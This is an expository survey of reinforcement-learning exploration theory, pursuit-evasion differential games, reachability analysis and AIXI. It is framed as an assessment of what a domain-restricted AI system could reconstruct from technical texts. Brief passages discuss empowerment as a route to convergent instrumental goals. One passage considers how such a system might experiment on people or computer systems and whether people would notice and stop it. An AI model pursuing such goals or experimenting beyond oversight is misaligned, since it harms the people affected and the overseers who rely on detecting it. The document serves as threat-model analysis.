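Exploration becomes much harder when a learner must take many correct actions in a row before it gets any reward. Suppose a lock has 20 positions. At each position, one of two buttons advances the lock and the other returns it to the start. Only opening the lock earns a reward. Someone who presses buttons at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, since (1/2)²⁰ is 1/1,048,576.

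Someone who writes down which button worked at each position makes at most one mistake per position, so the lock opens within 21 attempts and 230 presses. With 40 positions, random pressing succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, while keeping a record opens the lock within 41 attempts and 860 presses.

The most common method in practice, taking the action that looks best but occasionally acting at random, is not much better than random pressing. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* gives a theorem that on some locks of this kind this method needs on the order of Aˢ explorations, where A is the number of actions and s the number of states.

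*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a harder version with misleading penalties. A diver descends through a grid of N rows and N columns, moving left or right at each step, and reaches a chest only by going right every time. The chest is equally likely to hold a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each step to the right along that path carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The diver also has to learn which of two controls moves right in each square.

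| Method | How the diver chooses | Dives needed when N is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whatever looks best on current estimates | Probably never learns |
| Dithering | The same, with random variations | On the order of a million |
| Myopic exploration | Explores only if the next step will itself be informative | Probably never learns |
| Optimism | Assumes treasure until the chest proves otherwise | At most 20 |
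| Posterior sampling | Guesses treasure or bomb before each dive | About 40 |

The myopic diver gives up after learning the controls in the first square, because another step to the right brings a penalty and no immediate information. The step is useful because it leads to squares where the diver can learn more. Osband and colleagues call methods that take this into account "deep exploration".

### Planning a route to the unknown

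E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit", does this in any Markov decision process with a manageable number of states. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe how it works:

1. In an unfamiliar state, take the action that the program has tried least often there.
2. Once the program has tried every action in a state often enough to estimate the results accurately, count that state as known.
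3. From a known state, make two plans by value iteration. One earns as much reward as possible within known territory, and the other gets out of known territory as quickly as possible.
4. Follow the first plan if its reward is close to the best possible. Otherwise follow the second.

At least one of the plans is always good. If the best policy mostly stays among known states, the program can match it there. Otherwise, the best policy leaves them fairly often, so a reasonably quick way out exists. Every trip out helps to make another state known, and the number of states is limited. Kearns and Singh proved that the number of actions and the computing time grow only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the planning horizon.

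R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses only one plan. The program treats every unfamiliar action as if it gave the maximum possible reward, so planning with the Bellman equation leads it towards unfamiliar actions unless it has already found something as good. On the lock, R-MAX behaves like the person with the notebook. It also works in some games against an opponent.

Posterior sampling extends to these problems. The learner draws one complete environment from its belief, computes the best policy for it, follows that policy for a whole episode and then updates the belief. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) have language models carry out these steps. They say researchers have otherwise studied the method mostly in theory.

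All of these methods use ordinary dynamic programming on an incomplete model. E3 and R-MAX add only the idea of rewarding the program for reaching what it does not know. A system that had learned the Bellman equation from engineering texts would therefore have most of what it needs to work out these methods.

### Steering and probing at once

Control engineers face the same problem when they don't fully know the system they are controlling. Suppose a heating controller's valve has a 50% chance of being wired backwards, so that a setting of u changes the room's temperature by +u or −u degrees. The penalty each hour is the square of the error. The room is now at its target temperature, but in an hour a cold front will cool it by 5 degrees.

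Leaving the valve alone carries no penalty in the first hour. But when the front arrives, the controller still has no information about which way to turn the valve. The penalty is then 25 for doing nothing and 25 + u² on average for a guess of u. If the controller nudges the temperature by 0.1 degrees in the first hour, the penalty is 0.01, but the temperature change shows how the valve is wired, so the controller can correct the whole error later. A noisy thermometer would require a larger nudge.

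Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this dual control, because the same inputs have to both steer the system and probe it. In principle, the exact solution is to treat the unknown wiring as a hidden part of the state and solve the resulting POMDP. Arumugam and Griffiths trace the general form of this problem to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Robert Kalaba. They note that even in a simple environment, the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Optimism and posterior sampling avoid the exact calculation, but in general they do not give the best possible policy.

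### How much learning costs

UCRL2 applies upper confidence bounds to a whole environment. It works out which environments are consistent with the data so far, picks the one that would allow the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

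34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

They also proved that no algorithm can do well everywhere. Apart from some very small cases, for any algorithm and any given S, A, D and T there is an environment where its expected regret is at least

0.015 × √(D × S × A × T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Number of steps taken, each with a reward between 0 and 1 | 12 billion |
| S | Number of states | 10 |
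| A | Number of actions in each state | 10 |
| D | Diameter: the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route, for the worst pair of states | 20 |
| δ | Permitted probability that the upper bound fails | 0.05 |

Both bounds grow roughly with the square root of T, so a run four times as long has only about twice the regret, and the average regret per step approaches zero. UCRL2 needs the lists of states and actions as input, but no information about what the actions do. This makes the theorem a very general result about pursuing goals, one that applies equally to a warehouse and a chemical plant.

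Regret cannot exceed T, because the learner can lose at most one point per step. With the example values, even with just ten states, the upper bound falls below T only after about 12 billion steps, so it guarantees nothing before then. The lower bound after 12 billion steps is only about 73,000. UCRL2 may learn far faster than the upper bound guarantees.

Later work narrowed the gap. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduced the upper bound to about √(D × Γ × S × A × T), ignoring constants and logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a local diameter for each state, so that one hard-to-reach part of the environment matters less. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025)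 studies the very long run, where regret can grow with the logarithm of T. Its bound on the unavoidable part of the regret still increases with the cube of the diameter, although the paper suggests that the square may be enough.

### Exploring without a task

So far the learner has explored for the sake of one reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) separate exploration from the goal by having the learner first explore an environment without any reward. The learner is then given a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data.

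For each state, their algorithm rewards only reaching that state and learns a policy for getting there. It then runs policies chosen at random from this set and uses the results to estimate the transition probabilities. With these estimates, it can use value iteration for any reward specified later. It can ignore states that it has almost no chance of reaching, since they hardly affect the value of any policy.

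Preparing for every goal takes more data than learning one. For a single known reward, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to S × A × H²/ε², where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. Jin and colleagues prove that without a known reward, at least S² × A × H²/ε² episodes are necessary, up to constants, and their algorithm comes close to this minimum. With 100 states, preparing for every goal therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes as learning one.

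This is the strongest case for treating planning theory as general know-how. A system that had explored a laboratory this way, with no aim of its own, could pursue any goal stated in terms of the laboratory's states and actions. But the dataset would cover only that laboratory.

Other researchers give the learner an objective that doesn't depend on a task. A curiosity bonus rewards it for reaching something new. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), the bonus is 1 minus the new screen's similarity to the most similar screen already seen. A program rewarded for novelty could get stuck watching static on a television, because static keeps producing new pictures.

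Information gain avoids this in principle, because it rewards only observations that change the learner's model of the environment. A learner that knows a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, but it learns nothing more from seeing it. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) describes a related method, which keeps several models that all fit the data and looks for actions whose outcomes they predict differently.

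Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much influence an agent has over its own future. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions can carry about a later state. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot on an open floor that can stay still or move one square in four directions has an empowerment of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, over one step. In a corner it has 1.6 bits, and locked in a cupboard it has none. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids traps, keeps its options open and would value a key to the cupboard. These goals are close to the convergent instrumental goals that worried Hubinger, but here the designer has made them the explicit objective.

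These formulas complicate the argument that planning theory can do nothing until somebody supplies a goal, since the exploration literature already contains several ready-made goals. But someone still has to build the formula into a program that acts, because reading the definition of empowerment does not make a system seek it.

Such objectives have worked best in games. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber published in 2019, became a landmark for its scores in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where earlier learning programs often earned no points. It kept an archive of places it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there. According to *GameBoyWorlds*, curiosity can entirely replace the game's own reward in simpler environments such as Atari, but is not enough to finish Game Boy games. In those games, the researchers used it to find interesting pieces of play. It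 regularly found uses of a game's special mechanics, including some that their main agent did not know about or could not perform reliably. Researchers still ask when such objectives lead to exploration, as shown by the title of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), which cites the work on empowerment and information gain.

### Where the guarantees fail

UCRL2's bound depends on the learner being able to return from any state it reaches. Jaksch and colleagues explain that an exploring learner may enter a bad part of the environment and need up to D steps to leave it. If it can never leave, D is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

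Better mathematics cannot remove this problem. Suppose a learner earns 0.5 points per step by staying where it is, and a lever leads permanently to either 1 point per step or none. The learner can find out which only by pulling the lever. If it pulls and the outcome is bad, it loses 0.5 points per step forever, and it loses the same amount by never pulling if the outcome would have been good. R-MAX would pull the lever, because it assumes that unfamiliar actions lead to the best possible outcome. That assumption is sensible for a lock that resets itself, but dangerous for a valve in a chemical plant, where the damage may be permanent.

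Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, so later success cannot make up for early losses, which Kearns and Singh call "youthful mistakes". For the discounted case, they guarantee only that the program will eventually have a nearly optimal policy for the state it has ended up in, even if it has wrecked the instrument by then.

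Many successful exploration algorithms also had a way to start again. Go-Explore could reload a saved game to return to a promising place. Some earlier theory assumed that the learner could reset its environment, but Kearns and Singh did not need this assumption. A chemist can often make another sample, but a patient or an electricity grid has no saved state to return to.

Even states that the learner can never reach make exploration harder. After a million steps without seeing a state, the learner cannot tell whether it is unreachable or just very hard to get to. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that, for this reason, no efficient learner without prior knowledge can achieve logarithmic regret in environments with unreachable states.

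The number of states is another limit. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) emphasises that the lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. The bound grows with the number of states, which is astronomically large if every possible camera image counts as a state. The paper also shows that a learner can avoid this dependence in one kind of system, where a quantity such as the length of a queue goes up or down by one at a time.

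*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) presents HOMER, a program that exploits a different structure. HOMER receives complex observations that come from a small number of hidden states, and learns to group observations that behave alike. It consistently solved a problem where random search would find the best reward once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The method requires that each observation can come from only one hidden state and that the program can reach every hidden state with reasonable probability. Misra and colleagues note that exploring from complex observations is intractable in general without some such structure.

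The 20-position lock also had a helpful structure, because it returned to the start after a wrong press. If it reacted only after all 20 presses, each failed attempt would rule out just one of the million combinations. If every combination was equally likely, any method would then need about half a million attempts on average.

### What explorers know beforehand

People open such locks by knowing which combinations are likely. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, but if there is a 50% chance that the owner used a day and month, trying just the 366 possible dates gives a 50% chance of opening the lock. This shorter search comes from knowledge of people rather than from exploration theory.

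*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) points out that most exploration methods with proven efficiency are for learners with little prior information, and that they count as efficient even if learning time grows with the number of states and actions. A chemist, by contrast, knows that similar compounds tend to react similarly, and can therefore rule out thousands of experiments without running them.

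Prior knowledge can also mislead. A learner that uses posterior sampling never considers an environment that its prior gives zero probability, however much evidence it collects. Arumugam and Griffiths saw this failure in a customer-service task when the true fault was missing from the initial list of possibilities.

A domain-restricted system that knew exploration theory but very little about people would have to experiment on them to learn how they respond. That would be slow, and people might notice and stop it, which is some reason to withhold human models. There would probably be less protection when the system experimented on computer systems, because an engineering system might already know a good deal about them, and software often gives immediate feedback and allows many attempts.

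## Differential games and pursuit

A combination lock or a chemical plant can surprise an explorer, but only an opponent changes its behaviour to defeat one. Chess programs handle this by assuming that each side makes its best reply. Differential games extend optimal control to two players by applying the same assumption to motion in continuous time, where both sides steer at every instant.

### Isaacs and the best evasion

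The mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, where his colleagues were comparing rules for intercepting a moving aircraft. Each rule failed against some evasive move. According to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he realised that finding the best pursuit meant also asking what the best evasion was. His first report on the subject, in 1951, included a driver chasing a pedestrian around a large car park, and a police car that is not allowed to turn left chasing a fugitive through a grid of streets.

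Rufus Isaacs's colleagues called his work on differential games "too hard" and "not rigorous", and a journal rejected it. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, Isaacs published the theory only in internal RAND papers until his book appeared in 1965. One of those papers applied the theory to steel production, and INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, lists that paper among his selected works.

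Isaacs seems to have worked out much of optimal control theory without having read it. In his preface, reproduced in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, he wrote that he first saw the book by Pontryagin's group a few days after finishing his own manuscript in 1963, and that it used the same basic devices. One reviewer was surprised that Isaacs had not noticed how closely his method resembled Bellman's. This is some evidence that a capable reasoner can reconstruct the theory from a few problems about chases. The evidence is weaker because Bellman also worked at RAND, and Isaacs may have picked up more from his surroundings than he realised.

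### Two players in one equation

Suppose that one player chooses u to keep a cost low, while the other chooses d to make it high. V(x, t) is again the cost-to-go from state x at time t. Over a very short interval Δt, Bellman's argument gives

V(x, t) = min over u of max over d of [ L × Δt + V(x + f × Δt, t + Δt) ]

where the cost rate L and the dynamics f now depend on both players' choices. Stanford's *HJB, HJI, and reachability analysis* (2021), a set of lecture slides, replaces the last term with V + Δt × (f × ∂V/∂x + ∂V/∂t), which is accurate for short intervals. V(x, t) then cancels from both sides, and dividing by Δt leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

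−∂V/∂t = min over u of max over d of [ L(x, u, d) + f(x, u, d) × ∂V/∂x ]

Without d, this is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Isaacs accordingly regarded control theory as the theory of one-player games.

In the equation as written, the second player chooses after seeing u, which can be an advantage. Suppose each player holds down a left or a right button, and the first player loses 1 point a second while the buttons match. If the first player has to commit first, the second can always match, so the first loses 1 point a second. If the second has to commit first, the first player can always avoid a match and loses nothing.

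The order makes no difference under the Isaacs condition, which requires that swapping the minimum and the maximum leave the result unchanged for every state and every slope of V. The condition holds whenever u and d appear in separate terms that are added together, because then neither player's best choice depends on the other's. It fails in the button game, although the players can restore a single value, 0.5 a second, by choosing at random.

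### A chase across open ground

A pursuer at (0, 0) runs at 2 metres a second, and an evader at (3, 0) runs at 1 metre a second. Both can turn instantly. The pursuer wants to catch the evader as soon as possible, and the evader wants to delay capture.

The evader can reach a point first only if that point is less than half as far from the evader as from the pursuer. For a point (x, y), this means

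4 × [(x − 3)² + y²] < x² + y²

which simplifies to (x − 4)² + y² < 4. These are the points inside a circle with its centre at (4, 0) and a radius of 2, known as an Apollonius circle. The point on the circle farthest from the evader is (6, 0), directly away from the pursuer. The evader gets there after 3 seconds, and so does the pursuer. If the evader instead ran at right angles to the line between them, the pursuer could head for (3, 1.73) and end the chase after 1.73 seconds.

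Neither player can do better than 3 seconds. A pursuer who always runs straight at the evader closes the gap by at least 1 metre a second, whatever the evader does, so closing the 3 metres takes at most 3 seconds. An evader who always runs directly away from the pursuer loses at most 1 metre a second, so closing the gap takes at least 3 seconds.

The capture time is therefore the gap divided by the difference in speeds, and this solves Isaacs's equation. The left-hand side is zero because V does not depend on the current time. The right-hand side is also zero because each second adds 1 to the cost, while the evader adds 1 to the time remaining and the pursuer subtracts 2. The Isaacs condition holds because the two headings appear in separate terms.

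Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020) solve the same problem with two pursuers, each with its own circle, in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*. Suppose a second pursuer, as fast as the first, starts at (6, 0). Its circle is centred at (2, 0) and crosses the first circle at (3, 1.73) and (3, −1.73). The evader's best choice is to run to one of those points, where both pursuers arrive after 1.73 seconds. The two points are equally good, so the pursuers have to see which way the evader turns before choosing their headings.

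A different payoff changes the solution. Suppose there is only one pursuer, and the evader is safe once it reaches a door at (4, 1.5). The door is inside the circle, so the evader should run to it and will get there in 1.8 seconds, before the pursuer, who needs 2.1. If the door is at (4, 2.5), the pursuer can get there first.

### A faster car that cannot turn sharply

A faster pursuer always wins if both players can move freely. *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game* notes that solutions become much more complicated when the players have limited turning circles. The best-known example is the driver in the car park, which Isaacs named the homicidal chauffeur. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can change direction instantly.

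The pedestrian's best defence is to wait until the car is close and then step inside its turning circle. LaValle (2020), in *Differential Game Theory*, compares this to a bullfighter dodging a bull. If the pedestrian is close beside the car, the driver may have to drive away first to make room to turn back.

Let R be the car's smallest turning radius, s the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and ℓ the distance at which the driver counts as having caught the pedestrian. The driver can force a capture from every starting position only if

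ℓ / R > √(1 − s²) + s × arcsin(s) − 1

with the angle in radians. For a car with a turning radius of 10 metres and twice the pedestrian's speed, ℓ has to be more than about 1.3 metres. If the pedestrian is nine tenths as fast as the car, it has to be more than 4.4 metres. Below these limits, a curve called the barrier surrounds the positions from which the driver can win. A pedestrian who starts outside it can dodge forever.

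The formula gives only the winner. Finding each player's best path takes much longer, because the solution has several kinds of special line where a player has to switch manoeuvres or has two equally good ones. Weintraub and colleagues credit a later doctoral thesis by Merz with discovering two more kinds of these lines. Coates, in *An Investigation of the Homicidal Chauffeur Differential Game*, notes that researchers often cite the game although its complete solution is not readily available. Even for two players on open ground, knowing the general equation evidently leaves a lot of work to do.

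### Nature as the opponent

The second player can be a natural force, such as wind. In the control problem solved earlier by both Bellman's and Pontryagin's methods, a correction u kept the system's state x near zero, the penalty was x² + u², and the best rule was u = −x. Suppose that a wind d also pushes the system, so that dx/dt = u + d, and that the designer does not know how the wind will vary.

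Engineers can treat the wind as an opponent who wants to raise the penalty but has to pay c × d² for blowing. The equation becomes

0 = min over u of max over d of [ x² + u² − c × d² + (u + d) × V′(x) ]

Trying V = k × x² gives the correction u = −k × x and the worst wind d = k × x / c. Putting these back into the equation gives k = √(c / (c − 1)). The controller should correct about 15% more strongly than before if c is 4, and 3.3 times as strongly if c is 1.1. When c is very large, the penalty on wind keeps the worst wind close to zero, so the rule is nearly the same as the old one.

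If the system starts at zero, the total penalty is at most c times the total of d², for any wind. Designers want c to be as small as possible, but there is no solution when c is 1 or less, because cancelling a steady wind takes a correction of the same size, so u² alone equals d².

This approach is H-infinity control, a form of robust control. Its name comes from a measure of how much a system can amplify a disturbance in the worst case. LaValle notes that linear games with quadratic costs have explicit solutions, which is one reason the method is practical. The maximum over d covers every possible wind in one calculation and does not imply that the wind has aims.

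### Proving that a collision cannot happen

Reachability analysis identifies the states from which a system can no longer be guaranteed to stay safe. Suppose a warehouse robot moving towards a wall can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, but a slippery floor may reduce that by up to 0.5. From a speed of 2 metres per second, it needs 0.8 metres to stop on a good floor and 1 metre on the worst one. At 0.9 metres from the wall, it may stop in time, but its designer cannot guarantee it. The backward reachable set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the worst floor would cause a crash whatever the robot did. From any state outside that set, some braking plan will prevent a crash even on the worst floor.

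Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that a version of Isaacs's equation gives this set exactly. The controller tries to keep the system away from danger, while the disturbance tries to bring it closer. They deliberately let the disturbance react to the controller's current input, but not to future ones, because overestimating the danger is the safer mistake. They also let the disturbance freeze the motion at any moment. Otherwise, an aircraft that flew through another and came out the other side before the deadline would count as having avoided a collision.

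They applied the method to air traffic, where aircraft at high altitude must stay five nautical miles apart. For each pair of aircraft, they solved two games, with each aircraft in turn trying to cause a conflict. In about 1,600 cases from the control centre in Oakland, California, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Some false alarms are expected, since real pilots are not trying to collide. Isaacs had also linked pursuit games to collision avoidance in the 1950s, but he had both pilots cooperate to stay apart, so both maximise instead of one minimising and the other maximising.

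Removing the car park and the fugitive from a domain-restricted system's training text would not be enough to keep strategic reasoning out, because the system can get back to pursuit from the equation by giving d a different meaning. Isaacs wrote in his preface that control problems become games "by adjoining an opposing player". Removing the equation as well would take away an established way of proving that robots and aircraft are safe, since safety engineers use the same equation with d standing for a slippery floor.

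### What the equation needs

In the open-ground chase, the pursuer needs to know the evader's top speed but nothing about the evader's psychology. A system without human models could therefore still plan against a person this way. It would get only the guaranteed result, because exploiting a particular person's mistakes requires predicting them.

The guarantee depends on knowing the dynamics and everything the opponent can do. For example, the circle is wrong if the evader has a bicycle. The payoffs must also be known, and in the games described so far one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A chase comes close to this, but in most negotiations both sides can gain from an agreement, and neither knows exactly what the other wants. In these games, the players also see each other's positions throughout. Weintraub and colleagues quote Isaacs's view that games with restricted information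 were "the most vital area for future research".

Computing time has been the main limit in engineering, because the standard method calculates V on a grid, as with Bellman's equation. Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. Even a basic model of a drone has twelve variables (position, orientation and the rates of change of each).

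In 2021, Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network in a method called DeepReach. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes it, the network takes a state and a time and estimates V. Training starts at the final moment, where V is known, and works backwards, adjusting the network until the equation nearly holds at randomly chosen states. The method handles more variables than a grid can, but it needs a lot of data and still has trouble with complicated systems. A 2025 paper by Feng, Qiu and Bansal, cited in *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), combines this kind of learning with model predictive control.

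*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. Feng also trained a safety filter for miniature racing cars that takes more than 16,000 input values from the car's own viewpoint. The filter worked on tracks not used in training and prevented collisions on a physical radio-controlled car. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) deals with systems for which no formula gives the best u and the worst d, so the program must solve a small game at every sampled point.

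These results have weakened the limit on dimensions, but a learned solution is not automatically proven correct. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) points out that methods like DeepReach enforce the equation only locally. A network could come close to satisfying it at every sampled state and still classify a state as safe when failure from there is unavoidable. Researchers are therefore also developing formal error bounds for learned reachable sets, and *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) cites some of this work.

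## AIXI and universal agents

Every method so far needs some description of the environment. The pursuer in a chase needs to know the evader's top speed, and UCRL2 needs a list of states. AIXI is an attempt to define an agent that needs no such description and would do well in any environment a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter first stated it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is a mathematical definition that no computer can run.

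AIXI combines sequential decision theory with universal induction, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of how to predict data from an unknown source. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) develops AIXI in stages. The first stages apply ordinary sequential decision theory to agents that already know the probabilities of what will happen, and Hutter called them unremarkable. His new step was to replace the unknown true probabilities in the Bellman equation with Solomonoff's.

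### Building the formula

Suppose a program q simulates an environment by reading each action the agent takes and then producing an observation and a reward. A universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can run any such program.

AIXI keeps every program, however long, that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions. Each such program q gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. This weight is the probability of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Mixtures of programs represent environments with random events.

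AIXI then looks ahead to a final step m. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

where a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that fit both the history and one possible future, and the square brackets contain the total reward in that future. Each of the other sums averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action in the light of everything observed by then.

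Suppose that only three programs exist. The agent has two levers. It has pulled the left one once and received 2 points.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Fits the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

AIXI rules out program A. B has twice the weight of C, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. With one pull left, the left lever has an expected value of 2 points and the right one 1.67, so AIXI pulls the left.

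With two pulls left, the agent starts with the right lever. The result will show which program is correct. Under B the agent gets 0 and then switches to the left lever for 2, and under C it gets 5 twice, so its expected total is 4.67 points. Pulling the left lever twice gives only 4, although that would be the best plan if the agent had to fix both pulls in advance. Because the formula alternates between max and Σ, it includes the value of reacting to what the agent learns, so AIXI explores without a separate exploration bonus.

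### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to measure intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V, which cannot exceed 1, is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with 20 bits.

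Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. Looking ahead raises the score further. In one example, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. A learner that maximises only the next reward rests, while one that maximises the sum of the next two climbs. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

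Legg and Hutter claimed that the measure is general and unbiased, unlike IQ tests, which cover the abilities people consider important. They acknowledged that no program can compute K, so any practical test would be an approximation. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. Environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

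### Why no computer can run it

To apply the formula, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the history. Some programs take a very long time to produce their next output and others never produce it. No general procedure can distinguish the two in every case, which is Alan Turing's halting problem. A computer could run all the programs in parallel and add each one's weight once it had matched the history, but it could never calculate how much weight was still missing.

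*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's action and be certain to settle on the right one eventually. One obstacle is that two actions with nearly equal values can keep switching rank as the estimates improve. The result corrects *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), which had called AIXI limit computable. A program can eventually settle on an action within some small margin of the best, but there is no general way to know when it has settled.

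Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that runs in finite time and considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. He gives its computing time as roughly t × 2ˡ. If l is 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, 2ˡ is more than 10³⁰.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, journal version 2011), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes an approximation that runs on an ordinary workstation. It uses a mixture of prediction trees instead of all possible programs, and Monte Carlo tree search instead of the full alternation of max and Σ. The trees predict the next bit from the most recent ones (at most 96). The agent learned several small tasks by trial and error, without being given the rules. The table shows what it needed to play at or near the optimum in some of them.

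| Task | Actions taken while learning | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Listening for a tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, which has three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The largest task was a version of Pacman in a 17-by-17 maze, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could sense only nearby walls, the smell of food, and any food or ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts when a power pill made it safe to do so.

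Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a much simpler planner. It tried each possible next action, continued with random actions and compared the average results. It did as well or almost as well in most of the tasks. It did clearly worse on a harder tiger problem, where the agent had to listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door. Tree search gained an average of 3.97 points per action on this problem, while the simple planner lost an average of 0.97. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* attributes the similar results elsewhere to the choice of tasks, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

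In 2012 Hutter wrote that these results had finally answered the criticism that his work was only a theory. He thought it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error. MuZero later learned 57 of them, using neural networks where Monte Carlo AIXI used prediction trees.

### Bad priors

A universal Turing machine is like a programming language, and the length of a program depends on the language. If program C takes 8 bits in another language instead of 5, its probability is only 1/17, and trying the right lever is worthwhile only if at least 11 pulls remain. With fewer, AIXI keeps pulling the left lever. Both programs predict 2 points from that lever, so the points AIXI receives can't make C more likely.

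Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow a poor policy. For any policy that a program can carry out, however poor, there is an environment that behaves like Solomonoff's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward after the first deviation. Some universal machines give this environment almost all the weight. While the agent follows the policy, the environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. If the usual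 mixture has 1% of the weight and rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than about 0.01 from doing so.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, it can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The machine that defines the prior need not be very strange by the usual standard, since programs for the ordinary machine need only about 7 extra bits to run on it. Another machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before any program reads them, so all policies have the same expected reward for an agent with a limited lifetime.

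These results also undermine the Legg-Hutter measure. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and some machines give a policy of doing nothing a score close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every policy. If a rival policy acts differently at some point, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the original action and 0 forever after the rival's.

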